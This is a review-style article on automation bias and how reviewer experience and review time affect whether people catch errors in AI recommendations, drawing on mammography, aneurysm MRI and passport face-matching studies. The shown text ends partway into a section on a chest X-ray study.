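# Reviewer experience, review time and reliance on automated recommendations

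## What does reviewing a machine's recommendation involve?

In human-in-the-loop review, a machine proposes an answer and a person must accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Radiologists review software readings of scans, passport officers review automated face matches, and programmers review code that a model has written. Organisations use this arrangement when they want the speed of automation but do not trust the machine to act alone. The law can also require human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that it fails easily.

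Human review is a useful safeguard only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong. Findings on whether more experienced or slower reviewers notice these errors more often depend a good deal on what researchers measure.

### One scan, four outcomes

In a case that Gaube and colleagues use, a patient arrives in an emergency department after a fall. The hospital takes a CT scan of the head to check for an acute haemorrhage, or fresh bleeding inside the skull. An AI tool analyses the scan first. It highlights a bright patch and gives a probability of, say, 85% that the patch is blood.

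The radiologist opens the scan with the highlight already on it. She looks at the highlighted patch and should also check the rest of the scan. She brings knowledge that the tool may lack, for instance that a calcium deposit can also look bright on CT. If she accepts the recommendation, she reports a haemorrhage and treatment follows. If she overrides it, she reports something else. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, because the reviewer can stop a single bad output before it does harm. A developer who monitors the tool's accuracy for drift over several months also oversees it, but cannot correct an error in time for this patient.

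A reviewer's own look at the evidence is the step most likely to be cut short without anyone noticing, because a radiologist who studies the whole scan and agrees with the tool leaves the same record as one who glances at the highlighted area and clicks "accept".

Four things can happen, depending on whether the tool was right and what she did about it:

| | Radiologist accepts | Radiologist overrides |
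|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | She reports a real bleed | False rejection: she dismisses a real bleed |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance: she reports a bleed that does not exist | Catch: she recognises a calcium deposit |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A false rejection is the clearest form of under-reliance. A milder form is giving correct advice too little weight, for example when the answer is a number and the reviewer moves only part of the way towards the recommended one. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer detects and stops.

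### Where the idea of automation bias came from

The vocabulary for these failures comes largely from aviation. By the 1990s airliners carried computers that planned fuel-efficient routes, navigated and diagnosed faults. The industry had installed them partly to reduce human error, but Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that they would also create new kinds of error. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) uses the term "automation bias" in its subtitle. Two years later Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots who flew with computerised displays, and used the term for the errors that follow when pilots let automated cues serve as a "heuristic replacement" for actively looking for information and thinking it through. The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to read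 the computer's message instead of checking the instruments.

Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, *Automation*, distinguished two errors that the shortcut produces. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested for both errors in an everyday setting, the use of prescribing software. A doctor who changes a sound prescription because of a false alert makes a commission error, and one who overlooks a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared makes an omission error.

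To distinguish omission errors from ordinary inattention, Skitka compared students who had an automated aid with students who did not. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events, but it failed to announce six of the 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. On six further events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate, so anyone who followed the aid was making a commission error.

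Omission errors do not always fit the table of four outcomes. If the CT tool labels every scan, "no haemorrhage" is a recommendation, and a radiologist who wrongly accepts it has both over-relied and made an omission error. But many systems only flag suspected cases and show nothing for the rest. The reviewer then has no recommendation to accept or reject for an unflagged item, so a catch rate calculated over flagged items excludes these misses. If a hospital sends its radiologists only the flagged scans, they cannot catch a haemorrhage that the tool failed to flag.

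The idea of automation bias later spread from aviation to medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) use the term for a tendency to favour automated recommendations over one's own judgement even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. They treat algorithm aversion, an undue reluctance to follow automated advice, as its counterpart. Automation bias is also closely related to complacency, which is slack monitoring of a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) aims to explain the two together.

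Automation bias is a tendency in the reviewer, while over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation on a particular item. A reviewer can over-rely without being biased. For example, a junior doctor who cannot tell calcium from blood on a scan may accept a tool's wrong reading, but would have made the same mistake without the tool.

### Two reviewers and a hundred recommendations

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. Reviewer A accepts them all and ends with 90 correct answers. Reviewer B checks more closely and corrects 6 of the 10 errors, but also overrides 9 of the 90 correct recommendations. B ends with 81 + 6 = 87 correct answers.

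| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 85% |
| Catch rate | 0 of 10 (0%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| False rejections | 0 of 90 (0%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 87% |

A manager who ranks reviewers by final accuracy would place A above B, even though A contributed nothing. Ranking by catch rate would place B above A, but a third reviewer who rejected every recommendation without examining it would get a perfect score and rank above both.

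The acceptance rate is the least informative of these figures. B's rate of 85% is compatible with a final accuracy anywhere from 75%, if all 15 overrides replaced right answers, to 95%, if 10 of them corrected the 10 wrong ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example, in which the tool is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and the reviewer accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. The final accuracy can then be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which 7 the reviewer accepted.

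B still does better than chance. Someone who overrode 15 of the 100 recommendations at random would expect to override 1.5 of the wrong ones and 13.5 of the right ones, and would finish at 78% if every override of a wrong answer produced the right one. B finishes nine points above that, but three points below A because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Each one-point rise in the false rejection rate therefore cancels a nine-point rise in the catch rate. With a catch rate of 60%, B would improve on the machine with up to five false rejections and match it with six.

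As the machine becomes more accurate, the reviewer has less room for false rejections. If only 2 of the 100 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would have to reject fewer than about 1.2% of the correct recommendations to improve on the machine.

Schoeffer and colleagues assume yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong answer always yields the right one. When a diagnosis comes from a long list, a reviewer can reject the machine's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, which leaves final accuracy unchanged. Accuracy also gives every error equal weight. If B's six catches were bleeds that the tool had missed and the nine false rejections led only to unnecessary second scans, a hospital might reasonably prefer B despite the three-point difference in accuracy.

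Even the word "over-reliance" has different meanings for a single item and for the total. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that a reviewer under-relies when the acceptance rate is below the machine's accuracy, and over-relies when it is above. By that standard B under-relies, because B accepted 85% of the recommendations and the machine was 90% accurate. Yet B also accepted four wrong recommendations, and each of those is over-reliance under Raees and Papangelis's item-by-item definition. The item-by-item definition is the useful one for determining who catches errors.

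In live work, nobody knows which 10 recommendations are wrong. An organisation can calculate the acceptance rate from its logs, but to measure the catch rate it needs items with known answers, such as seeded errors, which are mistakes it deliberately places among the real items.

### When the reviewer answers first

Experimenters often ask reviewers for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards, because the final answer alone can't show whether the advice changed their minds. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this two-step procedure. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people don't give an independent answer before seeing the advice, and that people who do may stick to their first guess. Reviewers in these experiments may therefore be more independent than reviewers in hospitals.

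When a person's answers before and after seeing the advice are both recorded, the informative items are those where the first answer differs from the advice. Where they agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or kept their own view, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI, given that the AI and human recommendations differ.

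One measure of automation bias is the rate at which people abandon a correct first judgement for wrong advice. Medical researchers call each such event a negative consultation. This rate comes closer to isolating automation bias than over-reliance does, because the reviewer had already judged the item correctly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used it with pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images.

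A reliance rate depends on which items are counted in the denominator. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no items, the tool is wrong on 20. The reviewer's first answer is right on 10 of those 20, but she abandons it on 5 of those 10. On another 15 items, the tool is right and her first answer is wrong.

- The researchers behind *Adjust for Trust* (2025) would look only at the disagreements in which the tool was wrong, and would get 5 out of 10, or 50%.
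- The formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides by all disagreements, which makes it 5 out of 25, or 20%.
- Rosbach and colleagues divide by all the evaluations that people made with AI help: 5 out of 100, or 5%.

She behaves the same way in all three. She can have a "5% automation bias rate" even though she abandoned half of her correct judgements after receiving wrong advice, so anyone comparing percentages across experiments first has to check what each one is a percentage of.

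When the answer is a number, someone must also decide what counts as correct. Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the share that direct DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the cut-off as the true value. A drop in the estimate from 26% to 24% can therefore count as an error, while a drop from 80% to 30% does not.

The weight of advice avoids the cut-off. It expresses how far a person moved from the first estimate towards the machine's:

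weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the tool advises 60%, and she settles on 50%, the weight she gave the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues describe a weight of about 0.5 as generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate, though a tool that is clearly more accurate than its user would presumably justify a higher weight.

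The formula gives undefined or extreme values in some ordinary situations. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight has no value. When the two are close together, small movements can produce extreme weights: a first estimate of 58, advice of 60 and a final answer of 55 give −1.5. A final answer beyond the advice gives a weight above 1. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide the true size of the effect. They use a variant that stays between 0 and 1 because it divides the size of the movement by the sum of that size and the remaining distance to the advice. However, the variant ignores direction. If the pathologist who began at 40 reacts against the advice of 60 and drops to 30, it gives 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25, the same value as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice.

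A more serious limitation for studying how people catch errors is that the weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was good. If someone moves from 40 to 50 after being advised 60, the weight is 0.5 whether the truth is 60, which makes the move an improvement, or 40, which makes it a mistake. An average of 0.5 can also describe either someone who always splits the difference or someone who adopts half of the recommendations outright and ignores the rest. The second person might be judging every recommendation correctly.

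### Four things called experience

The meaning of "experienced reviewer" depends on how an experiment identifies experience. Rosbach and colleagues asked pathologists for their years in the field, in brackets from under five to over fifteen. This method is common and convenient, but years in the field can stand for several different things, and a reviewer can have one without the others.

Task experience is how much the reviewer has practised the judgement under review. For the head scan, this means how many head scans the radiologist has read, and perhaps how recently. Seniority is length of service or rank. A head of department with twenty-five years of service may now spend most of the week in meetings, while a colleague in her fourth year reads emergency scans every night.

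Unaided skill is how accurately someone performs the task without the machine, and only a test can establish it. People with the same caseload can differ widely in skill, especially in jobs where they never learn whether they were right. Unaided skill has the most direct connection with the catch rate, because a reviewer who cannot read a scan has little basis for judging whether the tool has read it correctly.

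Tool experience is practice with the automated system, or with AI more generally. A radiologist who has used the haemorrhage detector for a year may have learned that calcium deposits can cause false alarms, or that the detector is nearly always right and not worth checking. Romeo and Conti list professional expertise, AI literacy and familiarity with automation as separate influences. The distinction is useful because an excellent radiologist can be a beginner with the software.

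Experiments have often measured these things loosely or left them out. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly record expertise as a fixed self-report. Of the 22 experiments they examined, 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers, many of whom had no professional connection with the task.

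## Do experienced reviewers catch more of the machine's errors?

In experiments with radiologists, experienced reviewers usually catch more of the machine's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. The size of their advantage is less certain, partly because some researchers did not measure how well the same people read the same scans without advice.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers simulated the system, which let them choose which suggestions would be wrong. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Doctors use the category to decide on the next step, such as routine screening or a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were correct,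 which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's size and average experience with mammograms.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average mammography experience | 5 months | 13 months | 129.6 months |
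| Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, on average for five or six of the 12 mammograms compared with two or three.

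These percentages are a lower limit on the catch rate, because a reader could reject the wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong BI-RADS category.

When the suggestion was correct, any reader who rated the mammogram wrongly must have rejected good advice. Inexperienced readers did so 20.3% of the time and very experienced readers 17.7%. The experts therefore rejected no more good suggestions than the novices did, although some may have ignored a suggestion and reached the same answer independently. These results do not fit the usual account of experts. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that experts discount even superior recommendations, while novices follow poor ones without enough scrutiny.

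According to Diagnostic Imaging, inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two. They were also the most swayed by the system's errors. When it suggested too high a category, their mean score for bias towards the suggestion was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

The group labels do not separate length of service from experience with the task. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the groups' average experience as 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years. The middle group had spent only about a year of that time reading mammograms, which may explain why they did little better than the novices when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

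### The advantage over a whole caseload

A hospital may care less about the 12 wrong suggestions than about how often its radiologists end up with the right answer overall. That depends on the machine's own accuracy, *a*:

accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

In the last 40 mammograms the suggestion was right 28 times, so *a* was 0.70. For very experienced readers the formula gives 0.70 × 82.3 + 0.30 × 45.5 = 71.3%. For inexperienced readers it gives 0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8 = 61.7%. A more accurate machine would narrow the gap:

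| Machine's accuracy | Very experienced | Inexperienced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71.3% | 61.7% | about 10 points |
| 95% | 80.5% | 76.7% | about 4 points |

Very experienced readers scored almost 26 percentage points higher than inexperienced readers when the machine's suggestion was wrong, but a 95% accurate machine is wrong in only one suggestion in 20. With such a machine, about two-thirds of the overall gap in accuracy would come from the 2.6-point difference on right suggestions, which was not statistically significant. Very experienced readers would still catch more of the errors. In 1,000 mammograms with 50 wrong suggestions, they would rate about 23 of the 50 correctly, compared with about 10 for inexperienced readers.

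The machine alone would score 70% in the first row and 95% in the second. By Dratsch's figures, very experienced readers improve on the machine only if its accuracy is below about 72%, and inexperienced readers only if it is below about 49%. These thresholds are low partly because it is hard to match an exact BI-RADS category. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, found that radiology residents reading without AI matched the experts' exact category in 46.6% of readings, but came within one category in 88.6%.

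The calculation assumes that the accuracy rates for right and wrong suggestions stay fixed as the machine improves. These rates may change, because readers who seldom see an error may check less carefully, and a better machine's errors may be harder to recognise. The gap would be smaller than four points if the catch rate fell by the same proportion in both groups, and larger if only the novices stopped checking.

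### The missing baseline

Inexperienced readers in Dratsch's study were 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. The wrong suggestions accompanied 12 of the mammograms and the right ones accompanied the others, so differences between the images may explain part of that gap. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, mistakenly says that accuracy collapsed "despite the underlying images being identical". The study also had no one read the images without AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

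The 60 points therefore combine the help from right suggestions, the harm from wrong ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. Suppose the two sets were equally difficult, and that without suggestions the inexperienced readers would have scored 30% and the very experienced readers 70%. Right suggestions would then have raised the inexperienced readers' score by about 50 points and the very experienced readers' score by about 12. Wrong suggestions would have lowered the very experienced readers' score by about 25 points, compared with about 10 for the inexperienced readers, even though the very experienced readers gave more correct answers.

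Dratsch's experiment is good evidence that experienced readers are more often right when the AI is wrong. It cannot show how much of this comes from resisting the advice and how much from being better at reading mammograms. The bias scores do not separate the two either, since a novice may rate a mammogram too high even without the AI's advice.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment in which Adnan Taib and colleagues had experienced screening readers interpret 60 mammograms both with and without AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 cases. Readers found 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it, a drop of 32 percentage points due to omission errors.

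The set also contained 14 cases in which the AI had raised a false alarm. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these without the AI and 39% with it. The images misled most readers even without the AI, so the 39% figure alone would wrongly suggest that the false alarms were responsible. Comparing cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong would have led to the same mistake, by attributing the difficulty of the images to the AI.

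Another experiment with unaided readings found a smaller advantage for experience than Dratsch's figures suggest. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists review 200 mammograms, first alone and later with AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When the AI's advice came first, the least experienced readers followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. When the readers gave their own answer first, the least experienced wrongly revised it towards the AI's in 38.3% of the altered cases and the most experienced in 28.3%. Each group had two people, and the gap when advice came first was 25 cases out of 60 against 18, so one unusually trusting reader could have produced it.

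### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists search 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans contained at least one false alarm from the AI, and the other ten contained aneurysms that it had correctly marked.

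The inexperienced readers were residents with six to twelve months of neuroradiology experience. The moderately experienced readers were qualified radiologists with two or three years, and the very experienced were qualified neuroradiologists with four to fourteen years. None of them knew how the researchers had put the set together. Before the readers started, the researchers showed them five examples of correct AI findings and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images, both of which probably encouraged them to trust the AI.

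Readers rated each stretch of artery on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". In the table below, sensitivity is the share of real aneurysms that readers found, and specificity is the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared. Each cell shows the result without AI, then with it.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
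| False alarms that readers rated "certainly not present" | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Sensitivity per aneurysm | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
| Specificity per patient | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| Mean reading time per scan, in seconds | 228.2 → 164.1 | 156.5 → 126.2 | 153.5 → 117.9 |

In this experiment, the AI made the inexperienced readers doubt arteries they had confidently cleared on their own, but it also helped them find every aneurysm, when they had missed nearly a third without it. The very experienced readers had missed few aneurysms on their own, and they rated the AI's false alarms "certainly not present" as often with the AI as without it. They also read about 23% faster with its help.

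Kim and colleagues counted both "certainly not present" and "likely not present" as clearing the artery, so a move from the first to the second did not count as a wrong diagnosis. The fall in the inexperienced group's specificity, from 0.81 to 0.66, was not statistically significant. But the doubt led inexperienced readers to recommend more follow-up MRIs. They recommended one for 9 of the 30 false-alarm locations without the AI's marks and for 21 with them. For very experienced readers, the number went from 8 to 6.

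In ordinary practice, a reader who followed up every alarm would order many unnecessary scans. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, a tool with typical accuracy will be right in only about one of every nine cases it flags. Much of the reviewer's job is therefore to recognise false alarms.

With only three readers in each group, one careful or careless person can change a group's result considerably. Each false-alarm percentage comes from 30 ratings, but 30 ratings from three people are weaker evidence about radiologists in general than one rating from each of 30 people would be. Half the scans contained a false alarm, and the readers knew they were looking for aneurysms, so they may have been more alert than they are on a busy day.

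Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed that the developers had tuned the product to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might overlook. Taib's screening readers missed many of the cancers that their AI had not marked, which suggests that experts who can dismiss a false alarm may still miss an abnormality when the AI fails to flag it.

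### Why novices gain and lose the most

The inexperienced readers in Kim's experiment gave the AI's marks a lot of weight, which helped them when the marks were right and hurt them when the marks were wrong.

In a simple model of yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer working alone answers correctly with probability *s*. With the machine, she adopts its answer on a share *d* of items, regardless of whether it is right, and uses her own judgement on the rest. Compared with working alone, right advice raises her accuracy by *d* × (1 − *s*), because it helps only on items she would have got wrong. Wrong advice lowers her accuracy by *d* × *s*, because it hurts only on items she would have got right.

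Take a novice who is right 60% of the time alone and defers on 80% of items, and an expert who is right 90% of the time alone and defers on 20%:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy with right advice | 92% | 92% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 12% | 72% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles Dratsch's. The novice and the expert perform equally well when the advice is right, but the expert does much better when it is wrong. The novice gains 32 points from right advice and loses 48 from wrong advice, while the expert gains 2 and loses 18.

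Over a whole caseload, deferring changes average accuracy by a net *d* × (*a* − *s*), so it raises accuracy if the machine is more accurate than the reviewer and lowers it if the machine is less accurate. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the novice improves from 60% to 88% and the expert from 90% to 91%. If it is right 70% of the time, the novice still improves, to 68%, but the expert drops to 86%.

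So a novice can be right to defer to the machine as a general policy and still catch few of its errors. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see her improvement and could easily miss this weakness.

The model assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on items the machine gets wrong as on the others. But some images are hard for both the reviewer and the machine, as Taib's false alarms were. On those images, the reviewer has fewer correct answers to lose by following the machine, but she will also catch fewer of its errors.

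Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, measured deference only to correct AI alerts. They showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 emergency department doctors in Türkiye. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung. The doctors judged each image first without AI and then with it. In the subtle cases, they initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and in 211 of these (62.2%) they chose to order a CT scan after the AI's alert. All of these changes were improvements, but if the alerts had been false, the same willingness to change would have led to 211 unnecessary scans.

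### Experience and the theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain when people rely on an intelligent decision aid and how that reliance affects their judgement. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) divides the theory into three phases: the conditions for reliance, the short-term effects on novices and experts, and the long-term loss of skill in individuals and stagnation in whole professions.

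The short-term part is that an aid's effect depends on how well it matches the person using it. An aid that suits an expert's way of working may improve the expert's decisions, while a novice may decide worse with an aid that has more expertise than she does. She lacks the knowledge to evaluate its recommendations, so the aid can come to dominate the decision. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision‐makers’ judgments*, tested this with people at different levels of expertise and reported supporting results.

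The residents in Kim's study fit the theory only in part. The AI was better than they were at finding aneurysms, and their sensitivity rose to 1.00 with its help, so an aid with more expertise than its user can improve a novice's work. The theory better describes their response to false alarms, because they had to evaluate those recommendations and reject them.

Experience may also matter by changing reviewers' confidence in themselves and their trust in the system. *Lessons From The Literature On The Theory Of Technology Dominance*, a review of studies that tested the theory, proposes adding confidence and trust to the theory's account of reliance. Dratsch's inexperienced readers, who rated the system nine and themselves two, had little reason to prefer their own judgement when it differed from the system's.

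Cîrlig and colleagues recorded how confident ten residents were in each reading. The residents, who had three to twelve months of breast imaging experience, first rated 223 breasts without AI. At least four weeks later, they saw the AI's output alongside their original ratings and could revise those ratings. They changed the BI-RADS category in 23.3% of their lowest-confidence readings, but in only 3.6% of their highest-confidence ones.

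Overall, the residents changed 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7%). Of those changes, 60.6% brought the rating closer to the experts' consensus and 37.0% took it further away. The residents might have made some of these changes without the AI, but the study can't show how many because they never did a second reading without it. The researchers also planted no errors in the tool's output, so these percentages don't measure the share of its errors that the residents caught.

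### An answer of one's own

Skill should help reviewers catch errors because it lets them form their own answer to compare with the machine's. A radiologist who cannot tell calcium from blood will not notice when the software confuses them, and more time may not help. An expert can therefore accept advice that fits the evidence and question advice that does not, rather than simply deferring less overall.

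An October 2026 experiment by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, offers some support for this. The researchers gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases, each with a statement of the form "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%". Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a misleading one. Each resident saw only one version of a case, but the researchers could compare responses to the same case with right and wrong advice, which Dratsch's design did not allow.

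Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology. They all rated each case and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

| Correct choice of next step | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

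The early-stage residents did worst when the AI's estimate was misleadingly low for malignant cases, where mistakes are most serious. They chose the correct next step in 48% of those cases, compared with 92% of malignant cases where the estimate was right.

The advanced residents also distinguished better between good and bad estimates. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage residents. One would expect this difference if the advanced residents could judge each case for themselves.

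The residents were nearly immune to the wrong estimates, while Dratsch's very experienced readers, who had over ten years of mammography experience, gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. But the tasks were very different. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues described the findings in text, so the residents did not have to spot anything in an image. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a resident who understood the description could recognise them as implausible. Pesapane's radiologists had to notice a shift of a single category on a real mammogram, and even the most experienced followed the AI in 30% of altered cases.

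The advanced residents had more years of training and had also completed a breast rotation, so it is unclear from the experiment whether seniority or practice at the task protected them. The residents also never answered the cases without an AI estimate. Even when the AI was right, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS group for only 44% of malignant cases, which suggests they would have struggled with many of these cases anyway.

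Even when residents had put a case in the right BI-RADS group despite a misleading AI estimate, they chose the next step that fitted the estimate 19.4% of the time. Some may have been unsure of themselves. Experienced doctors can have other reasons for following the AI. Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because ignoring it could have legal consequences.

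## When does experience fail to help?

Years of experience help a reviewer catch errors only if they have made her better at the task, and in some jobs they don't. Passport officers are a well-documented example.

### Eight faces and one applicant

To detect people applying for a second passport under a false name, the Australian Passport Office runs new photographs through face recognition software, which returns a list of the most similar faces among existing passport holders. An officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant.

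*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a test based on this procedure. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and produced a list of eight faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with the applicant's own previous passport photograph, typically six to ten years old. Each participant worked through 180 lists and had 18 seconds per list to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched.

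| | Untrained people | Review officers | Facial examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 | 24 | 7 |
| Average service at the passport office | none | 8.2 years | 4.3 years |
| Correct answers | 47.6% | 48.1% | 69.1% |

The review officers checked about 60 such lists per working day on average, but they did no better than students and members of the public. Answering "no match" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers scored, but would have caught no fraud.

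The officers' years in the job were not significantly related to their accuracy. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so some officers were very good at the task, but an employer could not have identified them by length of service.

The facial examiners are specialists who investigate applications that the review officers have flagged. They had more training than the review officers and spent much more of the day comparing faces, but on average they had worked at the passport office for only about half as long. Two of them had more than 15 years of similar experience at other agencies.

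Their advantage came from rejecting lookalikes. They were less likely to choose one of the eight wrong faces when the applicant was not on the list, and less likely to choose someone else when the applicant was on it. But they were just as likely as the other groups to answer "no match" when the applicant was on the list, which is the mistake that lets a false application through in a fraud check.

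Officers may do worse at work than they did in the test. Half of the test lists contained a match, whereas White and colleagues cite one estimate that about one application in 400 is fraudulent. People tend to overlook things they rarely encounter.

### Practice without feedback

Earlier tests had found that long service did not make passport officers more accurate, even without software. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office compare live visitors with photographs on a screen. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The task was easier than the real job because the genuine photographs were only a few days old. The researchers also had to choose each impostor's photograph from a small, varied group of students, while a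 real impostor can look for a close double.

In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs at their own pace. The officers took much longer but were more accurate in only one of four conditions. In a third, a standard face-matching test, officers averaged 79.2% and the general population averaged 81.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests.

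White and colleagues suggest that the officers did not improve because they rarely learned whether they had been right. If an officer accepts a false photograph, the applicant leaves satisfied, just as a genuine applicant would. Officers may not realise that the task is difficult, because everyone finds it easy to recognise familiar faces.

This explanation is plausible, but the tests did not compare officers who received feedback with officers who did not. The examiners' results are consistent with it, because examiners worked alongside other specialists and could discuss cases and learn from their mistakes. But the examiners may already have been better at matching faces when they started. The passport office had no formal selection test at the time, though people who believed they were good at the work may have been more likely to stay. The results therefore do not show that training alone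 produced the 20-point gap. Nearly all the officers in the 2014 tests had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature, yet the officers scored no higher than the students.

Radiologists may learn more from practice because they sometimes find out what a biopsy or later scan showed. Even so, in the largest experiment on the question, experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI.

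### Who gains from AI on chest X-rays?

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. For some readings, they also saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that each finding was present, with no explanation or marks on the image. The researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five chest radiologists with at least ten years of experience.

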